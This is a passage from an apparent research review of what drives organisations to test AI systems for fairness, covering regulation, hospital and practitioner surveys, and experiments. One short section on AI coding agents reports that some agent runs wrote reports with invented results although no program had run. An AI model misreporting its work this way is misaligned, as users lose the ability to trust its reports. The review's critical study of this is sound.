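Even a law that already applies does not ensure competent testing. Deng and colleagues cite *Designing Fair AI in Human Resource Management* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2022) as evidence that testing can remain largely improvised despite regulatory pressure, even where organisations formally require it as a sign of commitment. Their review also lists the paper among several studies in which product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared to turn general goals into instructions developers could follow.

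### Laws that companies expect

Much of the regulation the auditors talked about was not yet in force. They mentioned the European Union's AI Act far more often than any other measure, and it was still a draft when Schiff and colleagues interviewed them between April and August 2022.

Companies act this early partly because preparation takes time. Auditors found that many clients had no list of their models, no record of which data had gone into them and no basic demographic data to test with. One auditor said clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits". Such a company can't comply with a new testing law in a few weeks. A participant in the study by Wang and colleagues thought that rushing to adapt later would be much harder than adjusting early, and someone at a large financial company said the company already followed stricter rules than the current ones because it expected change.

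Companies may also hope to influence the law. The participant who warned against scrambling thought that legislators would probably impose requirements that were harder to meet if companies did nothing voluntarily. A fairness test could then be worth doing even if it found no problems, because it would help the company argue that it didn't need a regulator.

A coming law gives staff a better argument inside the company. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners cite regulation to present responsible AI as a condition of doing business rather than an optional ethical exercise. This works especially well where a legal or compliance department already has money and influence. (The review relies partly on Schiff and colleagues here, so the two are not fully independent.) External consultants can add to the effect. One participant in the 2023 interviews said consultants base their advice on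 the trends they foresee, so their predictions about responsible AI can be partly self-fulfilling.

Suppose a company can add the records needed for fairness tests to a new system for $100,000 now, or $400,000 once the system is running. If there is a 60% chance that a law will require the tests, waiting has an expected cost of $240,000, so the company should add the records now.

But suppose the law, if passed, has a 50% chance of requiring different records, in which case the company would have to pay the $400,000 anyway. Acting now then has an expected cost of $220,000, only slightly less than the $240,000 for waiting. If the chance of a law falls from 60% to 40%, the expected cost is $180,000 for acting now and $160,000 for waiting, so the company should wait.

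An expected law has much less influence on companies when they doubt that it will come or can't tell what it will require. In 2022, one auditor predicted that companies would "not feel the heat for several years", as had happened with the EU's data protection law. Another complained that people talked about AI ethics without giving it a budget, and blamed the lack of well-defined regulation.

The auditor interviews and those by Wang and colleagues took place before US federal agencies began to retreat from disparate impact, so the interviews may overstate how much American companies now worry about future fairness rules. Companies that sell in Europe have more reason to keep preparing, because the EU has since enacted the AI Act.

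### When demand backfires

The fears that lead some companies to work on fairness lead others to hide that work or avoid it. A participant at a social media company said the company was working on responsible AI but was too scared of bad publicity to talk about the work or introduce anything that would make it visible. Such a company may decide not to release a fairer version of a product if it would attract attention. Outsiders also can't distinguish the company from one that does nothing, so customers can't reward its work.

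Only one participant described this kind of silence, so its frequency is unknown. Interviews probably underestimate it, because a company afraid to mention its fairness work is unlikely to encourage staff to discuss that work with researchers.

Wang and colleagues suggest that journalists work with experts to expose empty claims without unduly punishing companies for honest attempts that fail. This is sensible but difficult in practice. If a company publishes a test showing that its product works worse for women, journalists have good reason to report it, and competitors will notice that they avoided similar coverage by publishing nothing.

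One participant said some executives resisted responsible AI work because they did not want to set a precedent that others would later hold them to. For example, if a company publishes a fairness test one year but not the next, it will have to explain why.

The threat of lawsuits can encourage a company to test for fairness or discourage it. The participant who described this reluctance to set precedents said that press coverage makes lawsuits more likely, and that even a weak case could reach discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Those documents might reveal something embarrassing. Wang and colleagues count this fear as a reason for companies to take responsible AI more seriously, since a company with good practices has less to hide. But fairness test results are also internal documents, and this participant mentioned uncertainty about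 whether the work itself creates risk. A lawyer in the study of American lenders had a similar concern about testing without a legal mandate. None of these interviews describes a company that cancelled a particular test for this reason, though a company would have good reason to keep that quiet.

The prospect of new rules can also discourage companies from going beyond the current ones. One participant said that regulation might change unpredictably, so anything a company built beyond the current requirements might conflict with the next ones. This participant and the one whose employer already followed stricter rules both worked in finance, for companies with more than 50,000 employees, so neither industry nor company size explains why they disagreed. They may have had different expectations about the next rules.

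Five participants described cases where regulation, real or imagined, had hindered responsible AI. Some rules restrict the collection or use of the group data that a fairness test needs, and one participant's solution was to collect pronouns instead of gender. Another often could not tell what the rules required or prohibited. Two participants warned that badly targeted requirements cause confusion, or add work to low-risk products for little benefit. Companies generally prefer fewer obligations, so these warnings deserve some scepticism, but the complaint about group data is specific and other studies support it.

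A demanding approval process can give a small company a reason to leave the market. One entrepreneur told Winecoff and Watkins that the difficulty of getting FDA approval contributed to her company's decision to move away from AI products that she thought could save lives. Some start-ups looked for loopholes or worked in areas where the rules were unclear. These examples concern medical approval, not fairness, but a costly compulsory fairness test could affect small firms similarly.

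Demand can also lead companies to put on a show of responsibility instead of testing. Seven participants in the 2023 interviews said that bad publicity about how other companies treated their responsible AI teams had motivated their own company to set itself apart. One of the 16 participants objected that companies can look responsible without doing much, because nobody agrees on what would be enough. But the same person thought that a show could make room for more action, and another agreed that it could lead to real work. Wang and colleagues accept this only if companies get no credit for empty statements, which requires outsiders who can recognise a real test.

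## Surveys: how many organisations test for fairness and what predicts it

The best data on how many organisations test for fairness come from American hospitals. Surveys of software practitioners cover fairness in more detail, but their respondents don't represent any known set of companies.

### How many hospitals check for bias

The American Hospital Association invites every US hospital to complete a questionnaire on information technology. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), who work for the federal office that funds the survey, analysed two years of answers in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The questionnaire went to each chief executive, with a request that the person who knew most about the hospital's health technology fill it in. Among non-federal acute-care hospitals, 58% responded in 2023 and 51% in 2024.

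The relevant questions were about predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment. Some are machine-learning systems and others are older statistical formulas. Hospitals with such models in their electronic health records reported what share they had evaluated for bias using data from their own hospital or health system. The form gave one example of what to check, "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors", meaning that a model raises false alarms equally often in each group. This is close to fairness testing, but hospitals could also have counted a check that only compared diabetic patients with other patients.

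In 2024, 57% of the hospitals using these models said they had checked all or most of them for bias, up from 44% in 2023. Checks for accuracy were more common, at 71% in 2024 and 63% in 2023. The share of hospitals that had checked at least a few models for bias rose only from 73% to 74%, so most of the growth probably came from hospitals that already checked some models and began checking more.

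"Fewer than half check for bias" and "almost three-quarters check for bias" can both describe the same hospitals in the same year, depending on the threshold chosen. A study of the 2023 answers by Paige Nong and others, published in *Health Affairs*, found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those checked them for accuracy and 44% for bias. The study covered 2,425 hospitals, according to the University of Minnesota. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, wrote that fewer than half of the hospitals using such tools had evaluated them for bias. The 44% matches the share that had checked all or most of their models in the analysis by Chang and colleagues.

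Another 21% of the hospitals in 2024 answered "don't know" about bias. Since Chang and colleagues appear to have excluded only missing answers, about 5% of hospitals must have reported checking none of their models. The person filling in the form may have had no part in the checks. A special committee was accountable for evaluating models at 66% of hospitals, and IT staff at only 41%.

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 answers but also counted hospitals whose models were not connected to the health record. Of these 1,752 hospitals, 52.9% had checked most or all of their models for bias. About a third neither checked most of their models for bias or accuracy nor monitored most of them once they were in use.

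The 2024 figures do not cover the recent spread of generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, most often to write up conversations between doctors and patients. Their article covers who uses and supplies AI, but has no figures on bias checks. The 2024 question would also suit these tools poorly, because a program that writes notes has no false-alarm rate to compare, though it may make more mistakes with some patients' accents than with others.

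### Which hospitals check

The increase between 2023 and 2024 was very uneven. The percentages below are the shares of hospitals that had checked all or most of their predictive models for bias.

| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 46% | 62% |
| Independent | 30% | 31% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% |
| Non-profit | 38% | 55% |
| Government-owned | 35% | 43% |
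| 400 beds or more | 45% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 41% | 52% |
| Using the leading health-record vendor | 45% | 64% |
| Using another vendor | 42% | 45% |

Members of hospital systems gained 16 percentage points, while independent hospitals made almost no progress. A system can employ one team to test a model with patient data from all its hospitals, whereas an independent hospital has to find its own staff and data.

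The survey question also accepted tests that used data from the whole health system, so one central test can be counted once for every hospital in that system. For example, if a system with 40 hospitals tested its models at head office and 18 of 60 independent hospitals tested theirs, the survey would show that 58 of 100 hospitals check for bias. But only 19 of the 61 separate organisations (31%) would have decided to test. The national figure may therefore overstate the share of separate organisations that have chosen to test.

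For-profit hospitals had by far the highest rates. This is surprising, since interviewees at technology companies often said that commercial goals took priority over fairness tests. The most likely explanation is that hospital chains test models centrally. In 2023, 83% of the for-profit hospitals with predictive models used some that they had developed themselves, compared with 53% of the non-profits, and a chain that builds its own model can test it once for all its members. But the survey doesn't show who ran the tests, and profit may have motivated some of them, for example if a hospital wanted to avoid lawsuits.

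Nong's team also found that local checks were more common at hospitals that had higher operating margins, belonged to health systems or had developed their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. They were also more common for models that predict inpatients' risks than for billing models. The researchers suggested that some hospitals skip thorough checks because of the cost, because they lack technical capacity or financial incentive, because they underestimate the possible harm, or because they believe nobody requires the checks, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. These are the researchers' interpretations, not reasons that hospitals gave.

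The pattern fits what practitioners in other industries said about budgets, and it comes from a much larger and less self-selected sample. It also suggests that legal duties alone do not determine whether hospitals test, because federal anti-discrimination rules for health care apply to rich and poor hospitals. It is weaker evidence about demand, because a hospital with a high margin may have more money for tests, a more ambitious board, or more journalists and lawyers watching it, and the questionnaire did not measure those differences. The categories in the table also overlap, so the table cannot show whether a small independent hospital tests less because it is small or because it is independent.

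### Surveys of practitioners

Three surveys by overlapping groups of researchers, mostly at the University of Salerno in Italy, asked software practitioners about fairness work. All three recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. None can show what share of companies test for fairness, partly because of how the researchers chose the respondents.

Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, surveyed 117 professionals in May and June 2023. They asked people without experience of machine learning and fairness not to take part, and dropped 32 who said they had never worked on a project where fairness was a requirement. They also restricted the survey to people whose Prolific profiles described them as excited and highly motivated at work. These exclusions suit a study of how experienced people handle fairness,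 but they mean the survey can't be used to estimate how often nobody handles it.

Respondents compared fairness with six other qualities, such as accuracy, reliability and security, in the fields they knew. In most fields, the majority placed fairness below the other qualities. Medicine was among the fields where fairness did worst, placing far below most of the others, but in law it placed above accuracy. The results for single fields rest on very few people, since only 14 respondents covered medicine, psychology and the natural sciences, and 17 covered finance, economics, politics and law together.

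Yet more than three-quarters of the 117 respondents thought it worthwhile to address fairness at every stage of a machine-learning project. The interviews about competing priorities suggest that the two answers are compatible. Researchers who ask only whether fairness matters will therefore learn little about what teams do shortly before a launch.

At least 60% of Ferrara's respondents also had some experience with each of five fairness toolkits. This doesn't show that testing has spread since Holstein's 2019 survey, because Ferrara's respondents had all worked on fairness before and Holstein's survey was about teams' routines rather than individuals' experience with software.

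In *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues surveyed people who knew machine learning, but not necessarily fairness, about 28 practices. They split the practices across three questionnaires of nine or ten each and collected 155 usable responses in total, so only 47 to 56 people rated each practice. Respondents rated how often practitioners applied a practice, how much it improved fairness and how much effort it took, from "very low" to "very high".

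The four practices that respondents rated most frequent all involved preparing data, including searching a dataset for signs of discrimination and balancing it so that small groups were better represented. Respondents rated writing sets of fairness tests for a finished model as average in frequency. They disagreed about how often people used mutation testing, which means making small deliberate changes to a program to see whether the tests catch them.

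Voria and colleagues suggest that practitioners may favour practices that take little effort even when others would do more for fairness. This would fit the interviews about deadlines, but the survey supports it only weakly. Respondents rated three of the four most frequent practices as taking average to very high effort, and they did not agree that the fourth, balancing the data, took little effort.

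The frequency ratings are also hard to turn into a number. The scale had no "never", so respondents whose companies had never used a practice had to choose "very low" or "I have no idea". Fewer than 5% of the frequency answers were "I have no idea", which the researchers take as a sign of expertise. That is possible, but the list included quite specialised methods and many respondents were early in their careers, so some may have guessed a rating in the middle of the scale rather than admit they didn't know.

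### A direct test of what drives toolkit use

Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024), in *From Expectation to Habit*, surveyed 181 practitioners in September 2024 to find out why people use fairness toolkits. About two-thirds of the respondents were in the United States or Britain. The researchers screened possible respondents for programming knowledge and gave priority to people familiar with fairness and its toolkits.

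The researchers used a standard model of technology adoption called UTAUT2, the second version of the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology. In this model, people's beliefs about a technology affect whether they intend to use it, and their intention affects whether they do. The study included six factors:

- expected usefulness, or whether the toolkit would help people do their job better
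- ease of use
- social influence, or whether people who matter to the respondent think they should use it
- organisational support, or whether the necessary resources and infrastructure are in place
- enjoyment
- habit, or whether using the toolkit has become automatic

All six factors could affect intention, but only habit, organisational support and intention could affect use directly. Respondents rated statements about the factors and their intentions on a seven-point scale, then answered one question about how often they used fairness toolkits.

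Each link in such a model has a path coefficient, which measures its strength. The coefficient is the predicted change in one variable, in standard deviations, when another rises by one standard deviation and the remaining factors in the equation stay the same. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The coefficient from expected usefulness to intention was 0.465. If the standard deviation were 1.2 points for usefulness and 1.5 points for intention, someone who rated usefulness 1.2 points higher than an otherwise similar colleague would score about 0.7 points higher on intention (0.465 × 1.5).

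The p-value in brackets below is the probability of getting a coefficient at least as far from zero as the one reported if the true value were zero. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

| Factor | Link to intention | Link to use |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | 0.465 (p < 0.001) | no direct link in the model |
| Habit | 0.323 (p < 0.001) | 0.543 (p < 0.001) |
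| Organisational support | 0.090 (p = 0.242) | 0.091 (p = 0.091) |
| Ease of use | 0.056 (p = 0.531) | no direct link in the model |
| Social influence | 0.011 (p = 0.862) | no direct link in the model |
| Enjoyment | −0.067 (not significant) | no direct link in the model |
| Intention | – | 0.161 (p = 0.024) |

Expected usefulness was the best predictor of intention, and habit was the best predictor of use. The coefficient of 0.543 for habit is probably a misprint, because the other statistics in the same row of the article's table imply about 0.45, but habit is the best predictor of use at either value. The model accounts for 41% of the variation in use. The effect sizes in the article imply that this would fall to about 32% without habit and to about 39% or 40% without intention.

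Voria and colleagues conclude that practitioners do not consider organisational support or their peers' opinions critical when deciding whether to use a toolkit. The researchers interpret this as a "self-driven approach to adoption" and possibly a sign of high professional autonomy and ethical responsibility. If this is right, managers who want fairness tests should spend less time encouraging staff and more time showing them that the tools work.

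The estimate for organisational support is too imprecise for such a firm conclusion. Its coefficient for use has a standard error of 0.054, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.20. The true link could be zero, or stronger than the 0.161 for intention, which the researchers count as a driver. For social influence, the interval is about −0.12 to 0.14, so a strong direct link to intention is unlikely among these respondents.

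### Why the result clashes with the interviews

In interviews, practitioners repeatedly said that whether fairness work happened depended on their superiors and budgets, but the toolkit survey seems to show that neither matters much. Both findings can be right, because the survey covered people who already knew the toolkits, and pressure may have its main effect earlier, by determining who learns about them.

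Suppose 500 engineers work for managers who want fairness tests and 500 for managers who don't. In the first group, 300 engineers have learned to use a fairness toolkit, compared with 50 in the second. In both groups, half of those who have learned to use a toolkit use it regularly. A survey of only the 350 engineers who know a toolkit would therefore find no link between managers' wishes and regular use. Among all 1,000 engineers, however, 30% of those with supportive managers use a toolkit regularly, compared with 5% of the others.

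The model also describes individuals, whereas the interviews were mostly about decisions by teams and companies. An engineer may be free to choose between Fairlearn and AIF360 after a director has decided to test for fairness. Another engineer may like both toolkits but never get the data needed to use them. A team can also test without a toolkit by writing a few lines of code to compare error rates between groups.

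Social influence is also a broad category, combining colleagues, supervisors and anyone else whose opinion matters to the respondent, although a colleague's approval is very different from a director's order. The model has no separate variable for customers, investors, journalists or regulators, so it tests external demand only where that demand reaches engineers as someone's opinion or as extra resources.

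Another limitation is that the model has no direct path from social influence to use, only an indirect one through intention. Multiplying the two coefficients on that path gives about 0.002, which is effectively zero. An order from above could still lead people to use a toolkit without changing their opinion of it, and the model would not capture this. But this objection is only partly convincing, because someone ordered to use a toolkit next month would presumably say that they intend to use it, so widespread orders should have affected the answers about intention at least slightly.

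Some of the effect of organisational pressure may be counted under expected usefulness. Voria and colleagues note that people's views of a toolkit's usefulness may depend on how far their organisation expects them to produce fair software. A toolkit that finds disparities is useful for getting promoted if the company promotes engineers who find and fix them, but a distraction if it rewards only speed. The coefficient for social influence excludes any such effect because the calculation holds expected usefulness constant.

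Habit may similarly result from an earlier requirement. If an employer requires a fairness test before every release, an engineer might still run it three years later without thinking about the rule. In the survey, this engineer would score high on habit and perhaps low on social influence, because nobody needs to remind them any more. Habit is also so close to frequent use that its strong coefficient explains little. People who use a tool often tend to say that using it has become automatic, whatever their reason for starting.

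The researchers asked whether respondents' companies required them to use fairness toolkits, because they recognised that a requirement might affect use. But the article doesn't report how many people answered yes or whether those people used toolkits more, and the published model doesn't include the answer. A comparison between respondents with and without such a requirement would have been the survey's most direct evidence on organisational pressure. Without it, the finding that practitioners are self-driven is premature, since some may use a toolkit only because they have to.

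The survey is still evidence against one simple version of the argument from the interviews. Among people who already know the toolkits, general encouragement from others seems to add little once they have formed a view of a toolkit's usefulness. Managers who praise fairness without changing budgets, rules or rewards will probably achieve little.

### Where survey answers fall short

Respondents in these surveys did not have to prove that they had run a test. A hospital that carefully compared false alarms by race could give the same answer about bias as one that looked briefly at a vendor's brochure alongside its own data. The hospital survey covered evaluation but not what happened when a model failed. A rise from 44% to 57% could therefore reflect more paperwork without more corrected models.

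Hospitals' reluctance to admit that they don't test would inflate the overall rates. It could also distort comparisons if large hospital systems are more aware than small independent hospitals of what they ought to be doing.

Non-response adds further uncertainty. Chang and colleagues gave more weight to types of hospital that responded less often, based on characteristics such as size, ownership and region. This can't correct for bias if, among otherwise similar hospitals, those with nobody working on AI were more likely to ignore the questionnaire. If the true rate among the 49% that did not respond in 2024 were 40%, and they used predictive models as often as the others, the national figure would be about 49% instead of 57%.

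In the toolkit survey, respondents reported their beliefs and behaviour within the same few days, so the answers can't show which came first. Someone may use a toolkit because it seems useful, or come to find it useful after a manager has made them use it for a year.

The hospital survey has been run more than once, but the published percentages compare all the hospitals that responded each year, and fewer responded in 2024. They do not show how many individual hospitals started or stopped testing. Even data that followed the same hospitals over time would not show why they started unless it also recorded what changed just before the first test, such as a new budget, a patient complaint or a request from the board.

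## Experiments that vary the pressure on managers and engineers

Experiments can show whether pressure causes companies to test for fairness, but researchers have run few of them. The larger experiments on managers and engineers measured plans and predictions, not whether anyone ran a fairness test. Two later experiments, with only 51 and 12 participants, did measure this.

### Telling managers about regulation

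*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) analysed answers from 1,245 American managers in health care, transport and retail, all at businesses with at least 50 employees. Each manager read a short text about AI and then answered questions, which took about seven minutes on average. About a fifth were in a control group, whose text mentioned biased data, safety and privacy but no regulation.

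The other managers read one of four texts about regulation. The first described the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill that would require firms to report their AI systems' effects, including those on fairness and discrimination, to a government agency. The second covered the plans of the manager's industry regulator, the third existing law, including civil rights law, and the fourth California's privacy law. The team later published the experiment in a journal as *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2024).

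On average, managers planned to adopt AI in 3.4 business processes in the following year. Reading about the bill reduced this number by 0.55, or 16%, and reading about existing law reduced it by 0.62. The existing laws already applied to the control group's employers, so a reminder of them was enough to reduce planned adoption. The reduction occurred mainly in firms with revenue under $10 million.

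Managers also divided an AI budget among six categories. Reading about the bill increased the share for developing an AI strategy by 3 percentage points, or $30,000 in a budget of $1 million, and seemed to reduce the share for training staff. Lee and colleagues conclude that regulation makes firms "think". That might include thinking about fairness, but none of the six categories was for testing, so managers had no clear way to show that they would fund a fairness test.

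There is only weak evidence that the texts made managers more concerned about bias. Managers rated the importance of racial and gender bias on a five-point scale, and only the texts about industry regulators had even a marginal effect. An effect of that size would raise a manager's chance of choosing a given rating or higher from 50% to about 56%. The study made 20 such comparisons across five ethical issues, and chance alone would produce about two results this strong. The text about the bill mentioned bias and discrimination but had no clear effect on how important managers considered them. All four texts increased managers' concern about safety.

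### Changing the argument

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020), in *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, studied how arguments, rather than laws, affect managers' decisions. They recruited about 500 Americans with management experience for each of two studies. Participants read one case about using AI for hiring and another about lending, and said whether they would recommend each system. In both cases, participants learned that the algorithm treated groups unequally.

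Before their second case, a random third of participants in the first study read an opinion article that presented bias in AI as inescapable. Another third read one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than people, and the rest read neither. The pessimistic article reduced recommendations to adopt the system by 0.28 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical manager from the 50th percentile of enthusiasm to the 39th. It also raised participants' estimates of the likelihood of lawsuits or bad publicity by 0.19 standard deviations. The optimistic article increased recommendations by 0.19 standard deviations and lowered those estimates by 0.12.

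In these cases the algorithm's disparities were smaller than those of the existing process, so managers who rejected it chose the less equal option. The pessimistic article discouraged adoption even when participants imagined that engineers had spent six months on the problem. Cowgill and colleagues point out that human decisions are harder to audit, so abandoning AI may reduce a company's legal risk without reducing discrimination.

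Participants did not have to decide whether to run a fairness test, because the case gave them the result. A random third of them made the closest thing to such a decision when they chose whether to click a button to see how the existing process treated the same groups. Readers of the pessimistic article seemed less interested in looking, though only in some of the analyses. Clicking takes little effort, but it is an action rather than a stated intention.

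The second study suggests that a fairness team can be more persuasive if it changes how it presents its argument. Participants read an expert's report on the algorithm's ethics. For some, the report also repeated its claims in mathematical notation and was attributed to a physicist instead of a sociologist. This version contained no new arguments, but it changed recommendations by a further 0.21 standard deviations when the expert opposed the system and 0.27 when the expert supported it.

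### Rewards and reminders for engineers

In *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), about 400 engineers built models to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information in a job application. Most were attending a university machine-learning bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. They then used their models to predict scores for 20,000 new people whose real scores the researchers knew.

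The researchers randomly assigned engineers to four groups. One group got representative data, and the other three got data with a sampling bias against women. Of those three, one got no help, another got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and the last got the reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting for unrepresentative samples.

The researchers also varied the incentives. According to the trial registration, *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), each student had one of two accuracy thresholds for passing and one of two levels of extra credit. The researchers graded accuracy on a representative population, so a student could gain by noticing that the data were skewed. But they offered no reward for comparing errors between men and women.

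Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Engineers who had better data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to incentives, and these changes accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. Managers who demand fairer models without paying for better data may therefore get less effort as well as worse models.

The reminder improved accuracy mostly by making errors less scattered. If a model underestimates women's scores by ten points on average, making its errors less scattered does not close that gap. In their paper on managers, Cowgill and colleagues call reminders one of the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice and produced worse algorithms than engineers who received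 only the reminder.

### Experiments that recorded fairness tests

Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024), in *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, studied what data scientists do when nobody mentions fairness. They paid 51 people $80 each to build a model that would approve or reject loans without human oversight, and asked them to work as carefully as they would in their jobs. In the invented data, lenders had approved 60% of white applicants and 13% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.22.

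A program called Retrograde calculated the model's errors for each group and warned about other fairness problems. The researchers randomly assigned 17 people to see its notifications throughout the task, 17 to see them only near the end and 17 never to see them.

| | No notifications | Near the end | Throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender in the final model | 12 of 17 | 11 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
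| Average gap in F1 score between racial groups | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Uncomfortable deploying the model | 47% | 76% | 65% |

The F1 score combines two measures of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest scores among racial groups. With so few people, chance could explain the smaller differences in the table. Late notifications made people more doubtful about their models but barely changed whether they used race or gender. This is a reason to worry about companies where the fairness team joins only after launch.

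None of the 17 people without notifications calculated their model's errors separately by race or gender, although seven said in their survey answers that using race or gender was a problem. The sample is small, so the true rate of such testing among similar people could be as high as about 20%. But the result shows that skilled people can recognise a fairness problem without measuring it.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, observed 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience. In the first session, which didn't mention fairness, none checked their model's predictions for bias. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups of six for a second session at least a day later. One group's task instructions included a short story about discrimination, and four of the six checked for bias. The other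 group worked with Aequitas, a fairness toolkit, and all six checked.

The rise from none to ten out of 12 is large, but the researchers randomised only whether participants got the story or the toolkit. Everyone did the session without help first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants also shared their screens with the researchers and may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The toolkit group was almost certain to check for bias, since it had been told to use a program made for that purpose.

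The models' fairness improved much more with the toolkit than with the story. Dong and colleagues compared the share of positive predictions that were wrong for disadvantaged people with the share for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. The average ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 with the toolkit and from 2.05 to 1.65 with the story, though the second drop could easily be due to chance. A prompt may be enough to get people to test for fairness, but not to fix the problems they find.

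The experiments show that people often don't test for fairness unprompted and that a simple prompt or tool can change this. But participants in both experiments had no launch date or sales target to meet, so the results don't show whether the effect would hold under the deadlines that practitioners described in interviews.

### Instructions to AI coding agents

When an AI agent builds the model, the user's instruction plays a role similar to a manager's. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, asked two agents to build a program that detects skin cancer from photographs. They ran each agent seven times with each of four versions of the instruction. The basic version did not mention fairness, and the next added "Be fair towards skin tone". A more technical version set the goal of minimising the accuracy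 gap between light and dark skin, and the most detailed version also included suggested methods for reducing it.

One agent, AIDE, wrote no fairness tests when given the first two versions of the instruction. It wrote them in three of seven runs when the instruction named the metric, and in all seven when the instruction also suggested methods. The other agent, MLZero, responded to "Be fair" by using skin tone as an input and giving more weight to some diagnoses, regardless of skin tone. Even when the instruction named the metric, only two of MLZero's seven programs reported accuracy by group.

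More testing did not produce fairer programs. For the darkest skin tones, the programs often distinguished cancer from harmless lesions little better than chance, and giving those patients' photographs more weight in training did not help. Some AIDE runs produced reports with invented results even though no program had run successfully. The agents used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which newer models have far surpassed, so these failure rates are probably out of date. But a manager still needs to specify what to measure and check that the test ran.

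In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines* (2026), language-model agents wrote programs that included sensitive attributes in the training data simply to increase accuracy, as the human participants in the Retrograde experiment did.

### Why a stated budget is not a test

A manager who moves $30,000 to AI strategy in a questionnaire doesn't have to take the money from another project, as they would in a real company. Even after a real budget decision, a product team would still have to find the data and run the fairness test. The manager may also forget the text about regulation before the next budget meeting.

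Suppose 30% of managers in a control group say they would fund a fairness test, compared with 45% of those who have read about a new law. If a third of the managers who say yes in each group follow through, reading about the law increases testing from 10% to 15%, a rise of 5 percentage points rather than 15. If reading about the law changed only what managers thought they should say, it may not increase testing at all.

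The questionnaire may also underestimate the effect of regulation, because the managers in the experiment only read a few sentences, whereas a real law brings lawyers, consultants and a compliance date. The results don't show whether the questionnaire overestimates or underestimates the effect overall.

Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by linking answers to later behaviour. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), researchers gave German tax advisers information about AI and asked about their plans. They also recorded whether advisers unaware of AI tools for tax work clicked on a link about them, and whether firms advertised jobs in the following months. The information affected neither planned hiring nor job advertisements. Nearly all respondents agreed to let the researchers link their answers to outside records, so a similar study of fairness testing might be feasible if companies kept suitable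 records.

### A field experiment inside a company

A good experiment would vary the pressure on whole product teams, not on individual engineers, because teammates share code and talk to each other. A company could randomly divide its teams into four groups. The first would get a director's order to compare error rates across demographic groups before launch, the second two extra weeks and a testing budget, the third both, and the fourth neither.

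Varying the order and the resources separately is important because each may have little effect without the other. Suppose 10% of teams test for fairness with neither, 15% with the order alone, 20% with the resources alone and 60% with both. An experiment that gave orders only to teams without resources would find an effect of 5 percentage points and wrongly suggest that directors have little influence. The finding that engineers responded more to incentives when they had better data gives some reason to expect orders to have more effect on teams with resources.

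The experiment would also need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of teams that test for fairness. Few companies have that many machine-learning teams, so several companies might have to take part.

The researchers should identify tests from stored code and results rather than teams' accounts. They should record which groups each test compared, whether it happened before launch, what it cost, whether the team changed the model and whether anyone outside the company saw the results. All teams would need access to data on protected groups, or some could not obey an order to test.

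Someone who doesn't know which teams were under pressure should also repeat a sample of the tests. In an experiment within a real recruitment process, Ferman and Finamor (2025) found that candidates were almost 20% more likely to notice their own coding error when it produced an unexpected result. A team that expects its model to be fair may similarly overlook a mistake that makes the model look fair.

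Researchers would have to monitor every team in the same way because monitoring alone can change behaviour. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied on AI recommendations 14% less when a human resources specialist could see that they did. The company's existing logs would be less intrusive than an observer.

Customer demand may be easier to study. A large buyer could ask for error rates by group in a random half of its tenders and see how many vendors supply them. It would also need to request the underlying results, or it would measure only vendors' willingness to say they had tested.

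Companies might refuse to experiment on their own teams because the results could become evidence in a lawsuit, and because leaving some products untested could harm their users. A company that already plans to require fairness tests could avoid the second problem by introducing the rule to teams in random order and using the teams still waiting as the comparison. This would measure only the rule's early effect, and would underestimate it if waiting teams started testing before the rule applied to them.

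## Case reports: what companies did when outside pressure rose or fell

Experiments on individual managers and engineers can't show how a whole company reacts when a newspaper names it or a state attorney general investigates it. The best evidence on that comes from companies whose products outsiders tested, or whose agreements with the authorities are public.

Well-known cases are not typical, because researchers and journalists pay most attention to companies with famous products, and a company that fixes a problem makes a better story than one that ignores it. Suppose campaigners expose bias at 50 companies and ten of them fix it. If reporters later write about eight of those ten and four of the other 40, readers will see 12 cases and conclude that exposure works two times out of three, when the true rate is one in five. Well-known cases can show how pressure leads to fairness testing,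 but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### Public exposure: the Gender Shades audit

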